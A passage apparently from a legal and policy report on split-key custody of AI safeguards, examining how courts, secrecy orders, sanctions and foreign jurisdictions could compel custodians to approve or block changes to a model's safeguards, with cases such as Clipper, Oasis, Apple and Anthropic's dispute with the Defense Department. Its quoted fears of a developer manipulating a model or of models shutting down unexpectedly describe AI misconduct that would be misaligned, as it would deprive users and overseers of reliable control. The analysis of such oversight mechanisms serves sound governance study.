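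A court can still order each custodian to hand over their share. Objecting that one share is useless on its own is a weak defense when the order requires only that share. The cases can proceed at the same time, so seven custodians do not necessarily cause seven times the delay of one.

Splitting a key protects it much better against thieves than against court orders. If a thief has a 10% chance of stealing each share, independently of the others, the chance of getting at least seven out of nine is about three in a million. If each custodian has a 90% chance of obeying a valid court order, also independently, the chance that at least seven obey is about 95%. Real decisions are not independent, since custodians may take the same legal advice or follow the first court's ruling. Still, an arrangement that recruits trustworthy custodians will have many law-abiding people, who usually obey courts.

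If a custodian holds the key in an HSM and can't extract it, a court may instead order them to surrender the device and its PIN. Destroying the device after the order arrives would be as risky as destroying a share.

### The Clipper chip

The US government once proposed split custody so that investigators could obtain keys. In April 1993, the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which the NSA had designed to encrypt telephone calls. Each chip contained its own key, and the government split a copy of that key between two escrow agents.

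Each chip's key was split into two parts, one for each agent. Suppose the key is 1011. One agent receives four random digits, say 0110. The other receives 1101, which has a 1 wherever the key and the random digits differ. Either part alone reveals nothing about the key, but anyone with both can recover it by comparing them in the same way. The real keys had 80 binary digits.

During a call, the chip also sent an encrypted copy of the call's temporary key. Officers with legal authority for a wiretap would ask both agents for their parts, rebuild the chip's key and use it to recover the temporary key.

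This was a 2 of 2 rule, so a thief or a corrupt employee at one agency could not obtain a key alone. But the split gave little protection against the government, because both agents, NIST (part of the Commerce Department) and a division of the Treasury, answered to the president. The designers accepted this because they wanted the government to have access.

In 1994, the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed how to use the Clipper chip's encryption while defeating the escrow. The receiving chip checked the field containing the temporary key with a checksum of only 16 bits, so a user could try false fields until one passed, which took about 65,000 attempts on average. Few people bought Clipper phones, and the government abandoned the plan.

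Officials kept looking for other ways to guarantee access. In *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (1997), Abelson, Anderson and nine other cryptographers and computer scientists set out the technical objections. Stores of keys would attract thieves and tempt insiders. Investigators wanted access within hours, at any time of day and without the user's knowledge, which would leave key holders little time to check a request. A system that served thousands of agencies and millions of users would be expensive, and more complex than anything engineers knew how to build securely. Users could also no longer protect past conversations from later decryption by destroying the temporary keys after each one.

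In 2015, the NSA's director, Michael Rogers, revived the idea of split keys by suggesting that access to encrypted devices be divided among several parties. *Keys Under Doormats*, published that year by most of the same experts and several new colleagues, argued that the risks had grown with society's dependence on the internet. It also asked which countries' governments would receive access to a product sold around the world.

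These objections apply only partly to custody of AI safeguards. Nine custodians who approve a few changes a month do not have to answer thousands of urgent requests, and a stolen signing key does not expose old conversations. The objections apply much more to custodians who hold the decryption key for a model's weights, because that key is a single, extremely valuable secret.

### Escrow contracts, secrecy orders and warning statements

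Commercial escrow agents do not promise to fight subpoenas. Iron Mountain's standard agreement requires it to notify the supplier and the customer of an order to hand over the deposit, unless the law forbids it. It is then up to them to challenge the order, and the agreement does not require Iron Mountain to disobey a court. That is reasonable for a company that charges a few thousand dollars a year, but a custody agreement for AI safeguards would need a stronger promise.

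A custodian cannot give notice of an order that it must keep secret. A person who receives a federal grand jury subpoena is usually free to talk about it, but some American statutes let a court silence the recipient. The government used one of these, the law on recording devices, against Lavabit. The Stored Communications Act allows similar orders against companies that store or carry communications, but it is doubtful that the Act would cover a custodian who only holds a share. In Britain, a section 49 notice can include a secrecy requirement if officials have good reason to keep the matter from a particular person. Breaking that requirement carries up to five years in prison, but the recipient can still consult a lawyer.

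Secrecy about court orders weakens a split key in a way that the k of n rule does not capture. Seven of the nine custodians might each receive an order, believe that the other eight had not, and hand over a share on the assumption that one share could do no harm.

To get around a secrecy order, a custodian can publish a statement often known as a warrant canary. For example, the custodian might confirm in a signed message each month that they have received no secret demand for their share. If a demand arrives, they stop publishing, and readers can infer that they may have received one.

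US law is largely unsettled on whether a custodian may signal that it has received a secret order by ceasing to publish a statement that it has received none. Supporters argue that the constitutional protection of free speech prevents the government from forcing someone to publish a lie. The government could answer that stopping the statement by prior arrangement discloses the order just as surely as announcing it. No American appeal court appears to have decided whether a judge can order a custodian to keep publishing the statement once it is false.

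British law has a narrow defence for automatic warnings. A person accused of breaking a secrecy requirement must show that the disclosure came entirely from software designed to indicate that a key was no longer secure, and that they could not reasonably have been expected to prevent it after learning of the notice. A custodian who decides each month whether to sign a statement would not qualify, and one who could easily have switched off the software probably would not either.

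A missed statement is also an imprecise alarm. Nine custodians who each publish a monthly statement produce 108 a year. If each statement has a 1% chance of being late because someone is ill or forgetful, there will be about one false alarm a year. A real alarm would not reveal who had made the demand or whether the custodian had complied.

The warning can still be useful if the custodians have agreed on a response, such as calling a meeting and asking the developer whether it knows of a dispute. They could also bring forward the next refresh, so that a share an investigator already holds would not work with the new ones. A custodian who has received no order would ordinarily have no duty to preserve an old share. But a prosecutor might treat a refresh after a warning as an attempt to obstruct the investigation, so a fixed timetable is safer. If the custodians already refresh their shares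 every month, an investigator has to collect seven from the same month, and nobody has to do anything unusual when a statement fails to appear.

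## Court orders to sign, to refuse or to remove the check

The closest precedent for ordering custodians to approve a change to AI safeguards comes from cryptocurrency. On 21 February 2023, the High Court of England and Wales ordered Oazo Apps Limited, the company behind the financial application Oasis, to seize tokens that thieves had deposited there. The holders of the application's administrative keys cooperated the same day, and the tokens moved without the thieves' key.

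### The order to Oasis

The High Court published no judgment in 2023, so *High Court orders ethical crypto hack* (2024) reconstructs the events from American court filings and the public blockchain. In February 2022, hackers took more than $320 million from Wormhole, a service for moving assets between blockchains. Tai Mo Shan, a Cayman Islands company with an interest in Wormhole, replaced the money within a day and acquired the rights to the stolen assets. In January 2023, the hackers moved most of the stolen assets into Oasis "vaults" as collateral for loans.

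Oasis ran on smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain. Blockworks' *Wormhole Counter-exploit Forces Scrutiny of Multisigs in DeFi* explains that requests went through a proxy contract, which passed each one to a second contract containing the actual rules. Whoever controlled the proxy could point it to a new second contract. At Oasis, any 4 of 12 key holders had that power. The seizure went as follows:

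1. On 16 February, a group of friendly hackers showed Oasis how it could retrieve the assets, according to a company statement quoted in FXStreet's *Crypto assets tied to $320 million Wormhole hack retrieved by Oasis* (2023).
2. Tai Mo Shan applied to the High Court, which ordered Oazo to "take all necessary steps as soon as reasonably practicable" to seize the assets.
3. The key holders added an authorised third party to their group. Observers believed it was Jump Crypto, an affiliate of Tai Mo Shan.
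4. The third party upgraded the proxy contract and moved the tokens to a wallet controlled by Tai Mo Shan's lawyers.

By May 2024, the seized tokens were worth about $429 million.

Under the existing rules, only the thieves' key could empty the vault. The order was possible because the key holders could change those rules through an upgrade. Blockworks contrasts this with Uniswap, an exchange whose contracts nobody can alter. Uniswap's developers could not have carried out a similar order.

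In a statement quoted by OODA Loop, Oasis said its administrators had this access only to protect users' assets. The law firm Travers Smith, in *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key*, understands that it was not designed for seizing them. The court still made the order. Custodians of AI safeguards should therefore expect a court to look at what their keys can do, whatever their agreement says the keys are for. The third step is also relevant to them because, if they can appoint new signers, a court might order them to admit one who will sign what they refuse to sign.

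The court could enforce the order against Oazo because the company was present in the UK. Kobre & Kim (2024), the firm that acted for Tai Mo Shan, describes Oazo as a UK-operated company. An English court can fine a company that disobeys it, seize its assets and imprison its directors. The hackers, by contrast, were unidentified and took no part in the case. The order named Oazo, not the 12 key holders, but Oazo secured their cooperation.

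The case is a weaker guide to what would happen if custodians resisted. There is no public record of the court's reasons or of any resistance by Oazo, which later settled a claim to a $10 million reward that Wormhole had offered. Two published judgments deal with later stages, but neither explains the legal basis of the 2023 order. In *Tai Mo Shan Limited v Persons Unknown*, Pelling (2024) found that England was the right place to enforce a New York judgment against the hackers because the solicitors holding the tokens were there. In *Tai Mo Shan Limited v Oazo Apps Limited*, Pelling (2024) released the tokens by agreement between the two companies.

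The tokens also stayed in the lawyers' wallet for about 17 months, and Pelling added three days to the end in case the hackers wanted to object. The court could have returned the tokens if the order had been a mistake, but no court could take back dangerous instructions that a model had given people while its safeguards were off. Custodians facing a temporary order to weaken safeguards should argue first that the harm could not be undone.

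The High Court's order came soon after a related ruling about people who maintain software but hold no keys. Mayer Brown's *Stolen crypto* (2023) reports that on 3 February 2023 the Court of Appeal of England and Wales found a "serious issue to be tried" on whether Bitcoin's developers might have to help an owner recover stolen bitcoin. The court did not decide that they had this duty. Travers Smith, which acted in the case, argues that the answer depends on how much control the developers have over the code.

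### The All Writs Act and the two Apple decisions

In the United States, the government has tried to compel technical help under the All Writs Act, which dates from 1789. The Act lets federal courts issue orders that are "necessary or appropriate" to support their jurisdiction and consistent with legal principles. It supplements other powers, so a court that has issued a search warrant, for example, may order a third party to help officers carry it out.

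The leading case is the Supreme Court's *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977). The FBI had permission to record the numbers dialled from two telephones in a gambling investigation, but the company refused to lease the lines the FBI needed to do so discreetly. The Court upheld an order requiring the company to help. It reasoned that the suspects were using the company's own network, that the work was easy and the company would be paid for it, and that the FBI could not record the numbers without the company's help. The company also used the same kind of recording device in its own business.

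The government relied on this decision in 2016, when it wanted to search an iPhone used by one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. The phone might erase its data after ten wrong passcodes. On 16 February, a federal magistrate judge in the Central District of California ordered Apple to supply software that would remove this limit and let the FBI enter guesses electronically. iPhones accept only operating software that Apple has signed, so Apple would have had to sign the new software as well as write it. Apple objected, estimating that the work would take six to ten employees two to four weeks. The government withdrew its request in March after someone else got into the phone.

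On 29 February, Magistrate Judge James Orenstein of the Eastern District of New York had refused a similar request in a drug case. He held that the All Writs Act did not give courts a power that Congress had considered and chosen not to grant. He also thought that Apple was too remote from the crime and the burden on it too great. The government asked a district judge to reconsider, but dropped the request when someone supplied the passcode.

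No appeal court ruled on either decision, and neither binds other judges. The decisions left open whether a court can use the Act to make a company write new software, how much work is too much to require, and whether a court can order a company to sign software that the company considers dangerous.

The factors from *New York Telephone* would apply differently to a custodian of AI safeguards. A custodian is further removed from a suspect than a telephone company is, and does not help investigators as part of its business. But a signature takes seconds to produce, so a custodian could hardly object to the work involved. A more serious objection would be that the change might harm other people.

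It is also hard to see what warrant a general weakening of safeguards would help carry out. Prosecutors could more plausibly ask for something narrow, such as a version of a chatbot that keeps a particular suspect talking about a planned crime instead of refusing to discuss it. A government that wanted to remove a safeguard for all users would probably need a different law.

### Whether a compelled signature is compelled speech

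Apple also argued that the California order violated the First Amendment, which generally prevents the US government from making people express views they don't hold. Two federal appeal courts, the Sixth Circuit in 2000 and the Second Circuit in 2001, had treated computer code as speech but allowed the government more freedom to regulate what the code does. EFF added that signing the software would make Apple endorse it against its will. The government replied that the software was a tool and carried no message to the public. Neither magistrate judge decided the question.

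A custodian might have a better argument than Apple against an order to sign. Apple's signature on phone software means that the software came from Apple, which would have been true. A custodian's signature can mean that an independent person has reviewed a change and approves it. If the custodian had neither reviewed nor approved the change, a court that ordered the signature would be ordering a false statement. A custody agreement could strengthen this argument by stating that meaning in the list that custodians sign.

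However, American courts do order people to sign documents. In *Doe v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court allowed a court to make a suspect sign a form permitting foreign banks to release any records they had. It held that this did not violate the privilege against self-incrimination because the form did not state that any accounts existed. The case did not concern free speech, but a judge might take a similar approach and let a custodian publish a statement that the signature was given under protest, though the check would still accept the signature.

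### British notices to Apple

The UK has a more specific power, the technical capability notice. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the Home Secretary can give one to a telecommunications operator with the approval of a senior judge acting as a commissioner. The notice can require the operator to stay able to remove encryption it has applied, so that it can comply with later warrants. The operator must not reveal the notice without permission.

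In February 2025, the *Washington Post* reported that Apple had received a notice covering Advanced Data Protection, an option that encrypts users' online backups so that Apple cannot read them. Apple stopped offering the option to new users in Britain that month and challenged the notice in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal. In April, the tribunal refused to keep the existence of the case secret. The US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced in August that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. In October, the *Financial Times* reported that the Home Office had issued a new notice in September that covered only British users. Apple said it still could not offer the option in Britain. The government does not confirm or deny individual notices, so the public may not learn when one ends.

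These notices concern the state's access to communications and data, so they would be an awkward way to change what a model refuses to answer, even if an AI developer counted as a telecommunications operator. But a notice might require a developer to keep the ability to read conversations that custodians had helped to encrypt. If its custodians refuse to sign, an AI developer can also respond as Apple did, by withdrawing the service from the country that made the demand.

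### The US Defense Department and Anthropic

In 2026, the US government put heavy pressure on the AI developer Anthropic over restrictions that existed only in a contract. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, had used versions of the company's model Claude since 2024 and wanted permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

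On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree, according to the undisputed facts in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created with sabotage in mind. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide its services without the restrictions.

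The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950, lets the president require companies to accept and prioritise orders needed for national defence. Hegseth did not carry out this second threat, so no court decided whether the Act would have worked. Commerce Department rules let a company reject a priority order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that it did not sell an unrestricted service. The government could have answered that it wanted the same model, with one clause removed from the terms.

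Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Anthropic challenged these actions in two courts, which applied different laws and reached different results.

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco ruled mostly for Anthropic. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair procedure, and misused the statute behind one designation. She accepted that the department could choose its own suppliers.

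On 25 September, the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under another statute. Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design". Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority also took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

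The ruling lets the department keep removing Claude and barring its use in defence work. Anthropic asked the full appeal court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the full court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings in the government's favour in three major cases since 2018. Congress may also change the law. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) reported in July that a defence bill would prohibit designating an American company for declining contract terms.

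Lin's account of the facts separates the contract from the technology:

| Protection | Ordinary commercial Claude | Claude Gov, for national security users |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Trained to follow human values and intentions | Separate, specially tailored models |
| Live safeguards | Detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene | Record risk scores that Anthropic cannot see, and cannot intervene |
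| Usage policy | Full set of restrictions | Fewer restrictions, but including the two in dispute |

Lin called the policy for defence work "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not see how the department used the model, enforce the policy by technical means, or alter or shut down a model once it was in place. Neither court ordered Anthropic to retrain Claude or remove a filter.

A gate that covered weights, prompts and filters would therefore have played no part in the dispute. Anthropic could have deleted the two restrictions from its contract without changing any file on the signed list. For custodians to protect such promises, the developer must also agree not to change its usage policy without their consent, and a signature check cannot enforce that agreement.

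Such a gate might even have made the dispute worse. Hegseth told Anthropic that its competitors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. If nine outsiders could prevent the developer from changing its model, a military buyer would have another reason to worry about reliability. The government would not need to compel the custodians to sign if it could threaten the developer with losing billions of dollars in business. The legal defences against compelled signing do not prevent a customer from lawfully taking its business elsewhere.

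### Orders not to sign

Under a 7-of-9 rule, an order that forbids signing needs to cover only three custodians. In US federal courts, an injunction also binds a party's agents, and anyone else who knows of the order and acts together with that party. An injunction that prohibited a developer from changing its safeguards could therefore stop custodians from helping, even if it did not name them.

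A federal court can issue an emergency order without hearing the other side. The order normally lasts up to 14 days, and the court can extend it once for the same period. Custodians should ask any court that restrains them to allow urgent repairs and, if approvals expire, extensions of the current version's approval.

Sanctions can have the same effect without a court hearing. Under US emergency powers, the president can prohibit Americans from dealing with a named person or organisation without a Treasury licence. If the government listed a foreign developer, its American custodians would probably all have to stop approving its changes at the same time. Whether anyone can change the software matters here too. In November 2024, the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit held that the Treasury had exceeded its authority by sanctioning certain smart contracts belonging to Tornado Cash, a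 service that conceals the origin of cryptocurrency. Nobody could alter or control those contracts, so the court concluded that they were not property the Treasury could block.

Creditors can restrain signers too, as a case from 2026 shows. Arbitrum is a network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain. Its Security Council has 12 members, any nine of whom can change its core software in an emergency. In April, attackers stole about $292 million from a service called Kelp DAO and moved some of it to Arbitrum. Travers Smith describes how the council took back 30,766 ether, worth about $71 million:

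1. The council temporarily upgraded a contract so that it could send a transaction in the attacker's name.
2. It used this power to move the ether to an address controlled by Arbitrum's governing body, Arbitrum DAO, whose members vote on proposals.
3. It reversed the upgrade within the same transaction.

The council acted with input from law enforcement but, unlike Oasis, without a court order. Several companies then proposed a plan for releasing the ether, but before it could be released, people with unpaid American judgments against North Korea claimed it. They argued that the ether was North Korean property because North Korean hackers had carried out the theft. Gerstein, in *[Constitutional] AIP*, posted the claimants' restraining notice, dated 30 April, on Arbitrum's forum. It forbade Arbitrum DAO to transfer any property in which North Korea had an interest, and warned that disobedience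 was punishable as contempt. The three judgments listed in the notice total about $877 million before interest, more than 12 times the value of the ether.

The creditors' lawyers wrote the notice themselves, as New York law permits. Gerstein said that the federal court for the Southern District of New York had authorised its delivery, and The Defiant's *Lawyer Attempts to Seize Frozen ETH Linked to Kelp Exploit* reported that the court order was filed on 1 May. Permission to deliver a notice does not establish that the ether belonged to North Korea. Under the statute quoted in the notice, such a restraint lasts for a year unless the debt is settled or a court lifts it sooner. Creditors who restrain the wrong property can be liable for its owner's losses.

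Arbitrum used its power to rescue the ether, and so acquired something that two groups of victims wanted. Custodians who hold only signing keys are less exposed, because a signature on a safeguard change has no value to a creditor. Custodians who control the decryption key for a model's weights are at greater risk, because the weights are very valuable and, if the developer owed money, its creditors could try to restrain the custodians from releasing them.

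### When custodians cannot comply

In *United States v. Rylander* (1983), the US Supreme Court recognised a present inability to comply as a defence to civil contempt, but the person who claims it must produce evidence. American courts are much less sympathetic to people who arranged their own inability. In a 1999 Ninth Circuit case, a couple had put the proceeds of a fraudulent investment scheme into a trust in the Cook Islands. When an American court ordered them to bring the money back, the terms of the trust removed them as trustees, and the remaining trustee refused to return it. The Ninth Circuit upheld the contempt finding because it did not believe they had really lost control. A bankrupt trader, Stephan Lawrence, spent about seven years in jail over a similar trust.

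Custodians who never had the power to act alone are in a better position, especially if the arrangement began before any dispute and had an honest purpose. But they should avoid rules triggered by a court order, such as one that makes a device erase its key when it receives a legal demand. A judge could easily see that as another Cook Islands trust. A fixed delay on every change is easier to defend.

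Even a real inability may only lead the court to order something else:

| Situation under a 7 of 9 rule | Can custodians comply? | What a court might order instead |
|---|---|---|
| A court orders one custodian to sign | Yes, by signing | The same from six others |
| Three custodians lost their keys before the order | No | The developer to put new public keys in the check |
| The check delays every change by 30 days | Only after the delay | The developer to bypass the check |
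| The developer cannot alter the check | Yes, if seven sign | Signatures, or a new model without the safeguards |

If someone refuses to sign a deed, the High Court in England can nominate someone else to sign it, and US federal courts can appoint someone to perform a required act in a party's place. The law then treats the document as if the party had signed it. But a court's nominee could not produce a valid cryptographic signature without the custodian's key. If the developer can edit the list of public keys that the signature check accepts, however, a court could order it to add the nominee's key.

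Parties can also create such a power by agreement. Clifford Chance's *Code is law* (2023) points to the Digital Dispute Resolution Rules, which let an arbitrator "operate, modify, sign or cancel" digital assets. A custody agreement that adopted those rules unchanged might give an arbitrator the authority to overrule every custodian.

If the developer can remove the check, an adversary needs one court order against the developer instead of seven against custodians. A check in ordinary deployment software therefore gives almost no protection against a court with power over the developer. The developer could not plead that compliance was impossible, and neither could Lavabit's owner, who had the keys. A check in an enclave or an accelerator, combined with encrypted weights, could leave the developer unable to run an unapproved version.

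A court might then consider ordering the developer to build a replacement. The burden on the developer would matter under *New York Telephone*. If the developer had kept an unencrypted copy of the weights, its engineers could probably train away many of the refusals within weeks, which is comparable to the work Apple described. Without one, it might have to train a new model from scratch, at enormous cost. No court has decided a case like this, but a judge would find it much harder to call an order to train a new model a reasonable request for assistance.

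American law does not generally require a software company to preserve its ability to obey future orders. A 1994 wiretapping law excuses telephone companies from decrypting messages if they do not have the key. In Britain, however, a technical capability notice can require an operator to keep such an ability. Under amendments passed in 2024, the Home Secretary can also require some operators to give advance warning of changes that would reduce the state's access to data. A developer subject to that requirement might have to tell the government before giving custodians control of a decryption key.

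## Placing custodians in different countries

An American court can compel a custodian in San Francisco much more easily than one in Stockholm, so spreading custodians across countries can help a custody arrangement resist legal pressure. The spread has to suit the quorum, because even with nine custodians in four countries, one government, or two acting together, may be able to compel enough of them to force a change through or block every change.

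### How many custodians one country can hold

Suppose that c of the n custodians live in one country, and that its government can compel all of them. It can approve a change if c is at least k, the size of the smallest signing set. It can block every change if c is at least n − k + 1, the size of the smallest blocking set. To prevent both, c must be no larger than k − 1 and no larger than n − k. For nine custodians, the limits are:

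| Rule | Most custodians in one country | Fewest countries needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 4 | 3 |
| 6 of 9 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 of 9 | 2 | 5 |
| 8 of 9 | 1 | 9 |
| 9 of 9 | None, because any custodian can block | Impossible |

Governments also cooperate, so the designer should check pairs of countries. Suppose country A has three custodians, and B, C and D have two each:

| Countries acting together | Custodians | 5 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
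|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 3 | Neither | Neither |
| B and C | 4 | Neither | Block |
| A and B | 5 | Approve and block | Block |
| B, C and D | 6 | Approve and block | Approve and block |

If 5 of the 9 custodians must sign, no country can approve or block a change alone, but A and any other country can together do either. If a sixth signature is required, that pair can still block changes but can no longer approve them. Any two of the other countries can then also block, because four refusals are enough. If seven signatures were required, A could block changes alone.

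Spreading the custodians across more countries would help. If five countries had two, two, two, two and one, no two countries could together approve or block a change under a 5 of 9 rule. Under a 6 of 9 rule, four custodians could block a change, so no two countries could have more than three between them. Only one country could then have two custodians, and the arrangement would need eight countries. Finding qualified people in eight countries with reliable courts may be harder than accepting that two governments could block a change. The risk of a block matters most if approvals expire.

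If each custodian has a separate key, the check can count countries as well as signatures. A 5 of 9 rule that also required signatures from at least three countries would prevent countries A and B from approving a change together. Any two of the four countries could then block a change, because the other two would be one country short. But the check would rely on the country recorded for each key, which may not be the only country with power over that custodian.

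### Citizenship, employers, cloud services and travel

A custodian should count towards every country that has power over them. Suppose that one of B's custodians is a citizen of A, and one of C's works for a company with its headquarters in A. A's total rises from three to five, enough to approve or block alone under 5 of 9. This count is a worst case, because a government usually has less power over a citizen abroad than over a resident.

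A US federal court can still subpoena an American citizen who lives abroad. In *Blackmer v. United States* (1932), the Supreme Court upheld contempt fines against an American in France who had ignored subpoenas to testify. A custodian with a house or a bank account in the United States could lose the house or the money even if they never went back.

A court can also reach custodians more directly through their employer, by putting pressure on a parent company that can then put pressure on a foreign subsidiary's staff. Custodians may also share a supplier. If all nine rent HSMs from one cloud company, that company may be unable to extract their keys, but a court order or sanctions could make it close all their accounts on the same day, leaving custodians in nine countries unable to sign.

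Travelling abroad, even briefly, exposes custodians to another country's courts and police. American courts can generally claim jurisdiction over a visitor who receives legal papers while in the country, and border officers may search luggage and devices. A key ceremony that brings seven custodians together puts a whole signing set in one country. Custodians can avoid this by signing separately at home, and those who travel should leave their keys behind.

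### How a court reaches across a border

The most direct method is an order against a person or company already under the court's jurisdiction. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019) explains that American courts establish jurisdiction most readily over companies located in the United States. For a foreign company that serves American customers, they consider the nature, quantity and quality of its contacts with the country. A German institute that regularly approved changes for a Californian developer might arguably have enough contacts for a case about those approvals, but the law on this is not settled.

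Such an order can demand an act as well as data, as the English order to Oazo did. An order against a custodian with no ties to the court's country is harder to enforce. Under English common law, for example, courts enforce a foreign judgment only if it is for a fixed sum of money, so an American order to sign would not take effect in England by itself.

Mutual legal assistance is a slower route that governments use in criminal cases. One government asks another for evidence under a treaty. The second government reviews the request under its own legal standards, obtains a court order if it needs one, and sends the evidence. The U.S. Department of Justice says this can take many months. An investigator who needed seven shares from custodians in five countries might have to make four or five requests, and would fail if two countries with two custodians each refused.

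Two newer laws avoid much of this delay, but only for data that service providers hold. The first is the US CLOUD Act of March 2018, which Congress passed in response to a 2016 appeals court ruling that Microsoft did not have to disclose data stored on a server in Ireland. The section it added to the U.S. Code, *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records* (2018), requires a provider to disclose customer data in its "possession, custody, or control" whether the data is inside or outside the United States. The section applies to companies that carry communications or offer computer storage or processing to the public, so it does not cover a custodian who keeps a share in a safe. But if the custodian keeps a backup of the share with an American cloud company, investigators could use a warrant to get it from the company without the custodian's help.

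The CLOUD Act also lets the United States make agreements with other countries in which each country removes legal barriers that would stop its providers from answering the other's orders in investigations of serious crime. These agreements do not require a provider to comply with an order or to decrypt data, but they also do not prevent a country from ordering decryption under its own law.

The second law is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1543 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the e-Evidence Regulation. Since 18 August 2026, authorities in one member state have been able to order a service provider established or represented in another to produce or preserve electronic evidence for a criminal case. They send the order directly to the provider's office or legal representative, wherever the data is stored. The regulation does not bind Denmark, and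 Houthoff's *The EU e-Evidence Regulation enters into force* (2026) reported significant gaps in how the Netherlands and many other member states had implemented it.

The regulation covers communications services, domain-name services and online services that store or process users' data as an essential part of the service. It excludes services such as online legal advice, where storage is incidental. A custodian who only reviews and signs changes probably falls outside the regulation, while an escrow agent that stores clients' files online may fall within it. An order covers only data the provider has when it receives the order, and the provider does not have to decrypt anything.

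This limit is important for signing keys. A signature on a new safeguard change does not exist until a custodian makes it, so an order for stored data cannot require one:

| Method | Can it obtain a stored share? | Can it require a new signature? |
|---|---|---|
| Order against someone within the court's jurisdiction | Yes, if that person controls the share | Possibly, if the court's own law allows it |
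| Mutual legal assistance | Yes, if the custodian's country agrees | Unlikely, since its main purpose is to gather evidence |
| CLOUD Act | Yes, from a covered provider | No |
| e-Evidence Regulation | Yes, from a covered provider | No |

Placing custodians in two EU countries therefore protects shares stored online less than it appears to. For signatures, each country still has its own courts and its own laws on what those courts can compel. A custodian can avoid most of the exposure under both laws by keeping the key or share in their own HSM with no online backup.

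### When one country orders what another forbids

A custodian may receive an American order to disclose something that their own country's law forbids them to reveal. The leading American decision on this conflict is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Société Nat. Ind. Aéro. v. U. S. Dist. Court* (1987), usually known as *Aérospatiale*. In 1980, a light aircraft made by two French companies, one of them owned by the French government, crashed in Iowa, injuring the pilot and a passenger. The resulting lawsuits included demands for documents in France.

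The companies argued that the Americans had to use the Hague Evidence Convention, a treaty on obtaining evidence abroad in civil cases. They also relied on a French blocking statute, a law that makes it a crime to supply certain information for use in foreign proceedings. The Court held that the treaty was optional, and that a blocking statute does not take away an American court's power to order a party within its jurisdiction to produce evidence. Judges should instead weigh the circumstances of each case. The Court listed five factors, which might apply to a custodian's share as follows:

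- **Importance to the case.** One share of a decryption key is useless alone but may be essential as the last of seven.
- **How specific the request is.** A demand for one share is very specific, which helps the side that wants it.
- **Whether the information originated in the United States.** A share that the custodian helped to generate abroad did not, whereas one that an American developer made and posted did.
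- **Other ways to get it.** The custodian could point to other custodians, or to a developer that has its own copy of the protected data.
- **The two countries' interests.** A foreign law written to protect AI safeguards would count for more than a general ban on sending documents abroad.

*Aérospatiale* concerned evidence, and the Court did not consider an order to use a key. The French statute would probably not help much against such an order, because a signature approving a safeguard change is not information for a foreign case. Other blocking laws are broader. A student post for the Fordham International Law Journal cites rules that China introduced in 2021 to counter the application of foreign laws beyond their borders. It also cites a 2018 article with a title about why US courts "ignore" blocking statutes, so custodians have reason not to rely on one to defeat a US order.

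The e-Evidence Regulation gives providers a more definite procedure for objecting. A provider that believes an order conflicts with the law of a non-EU country has ten days to object. If the issuing authority wants to maintain the order, a court in that authority's country must review it, and the provider need not comply in the meantime. The court first decides whether the foreign law prohibits disclosure. If it does, the court can still uphold the order after weighing factors such as the interest the foreign law protects, the case's connection to each country and the penalties the provider might face. The provider cannot object merely because the data is stored abroad or because the other country has no similar type of order.

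Being in another country is a weak defence by itself once a court has jurisdiction over the custodian. A promise in the custody agreement does not count as a legal prohibition in the custodian's own country. A country that wanted to host custodians could forbid them by law to sign under a foreign order, but a custodian with property or family in the country that issued the order might still have to choose which law to break.

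### The volunteers' countries and the operator's country

The DNS root shows that where custodians live can matter very little. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists the 21 current volunteers under 17 different country codes. At each of the two sites, the seven Crypto Officers come from seven different countries. Two of the seven Recovery Key Share Holders are from the United States, and it would take three to block recovery of the backup. No country has held three of the seven places in any of the groups since ICANN first filled them in 2010.

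The volunteers therefore easily meet the geographic rule. But ICANN is a California corporation, and its affiliate PTI has its address in Los Angeles. Verisign and both key management facilities are also in the United States, so even a group of signers from different countries normally meets in one room there.

An American court that wanted to change the root would have little reason to pursue a volunteer in Chile or Sri Lanka, because it could order ICANN and Verisign to make the change.

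### The attempt to seize Iran's domain

Creditors asked American courts to do roughly that in 2014. The US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit decided the case unanimously in *Weinstein v. Islamic Republic of Iran* (Henderson, 2016). The creditors were victims of terrorist attacks and their families, who had won American judgments totaling almost $1.8 billion against Iran, Syria and North Korea. To collect, they served ICANN with writs of attachment, which are orders that freeze or seize a debtor's property that someone else holds. The writs covered the countries' top-level domains, including .ir for Iran, and related internet addresses.

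The creditors also served subpoenas for information, but they mainly wanted to make ICANN transfer the management of .ir so that they could sell or license the right to run it. Whoever ran the domain could charge people to register names in it.

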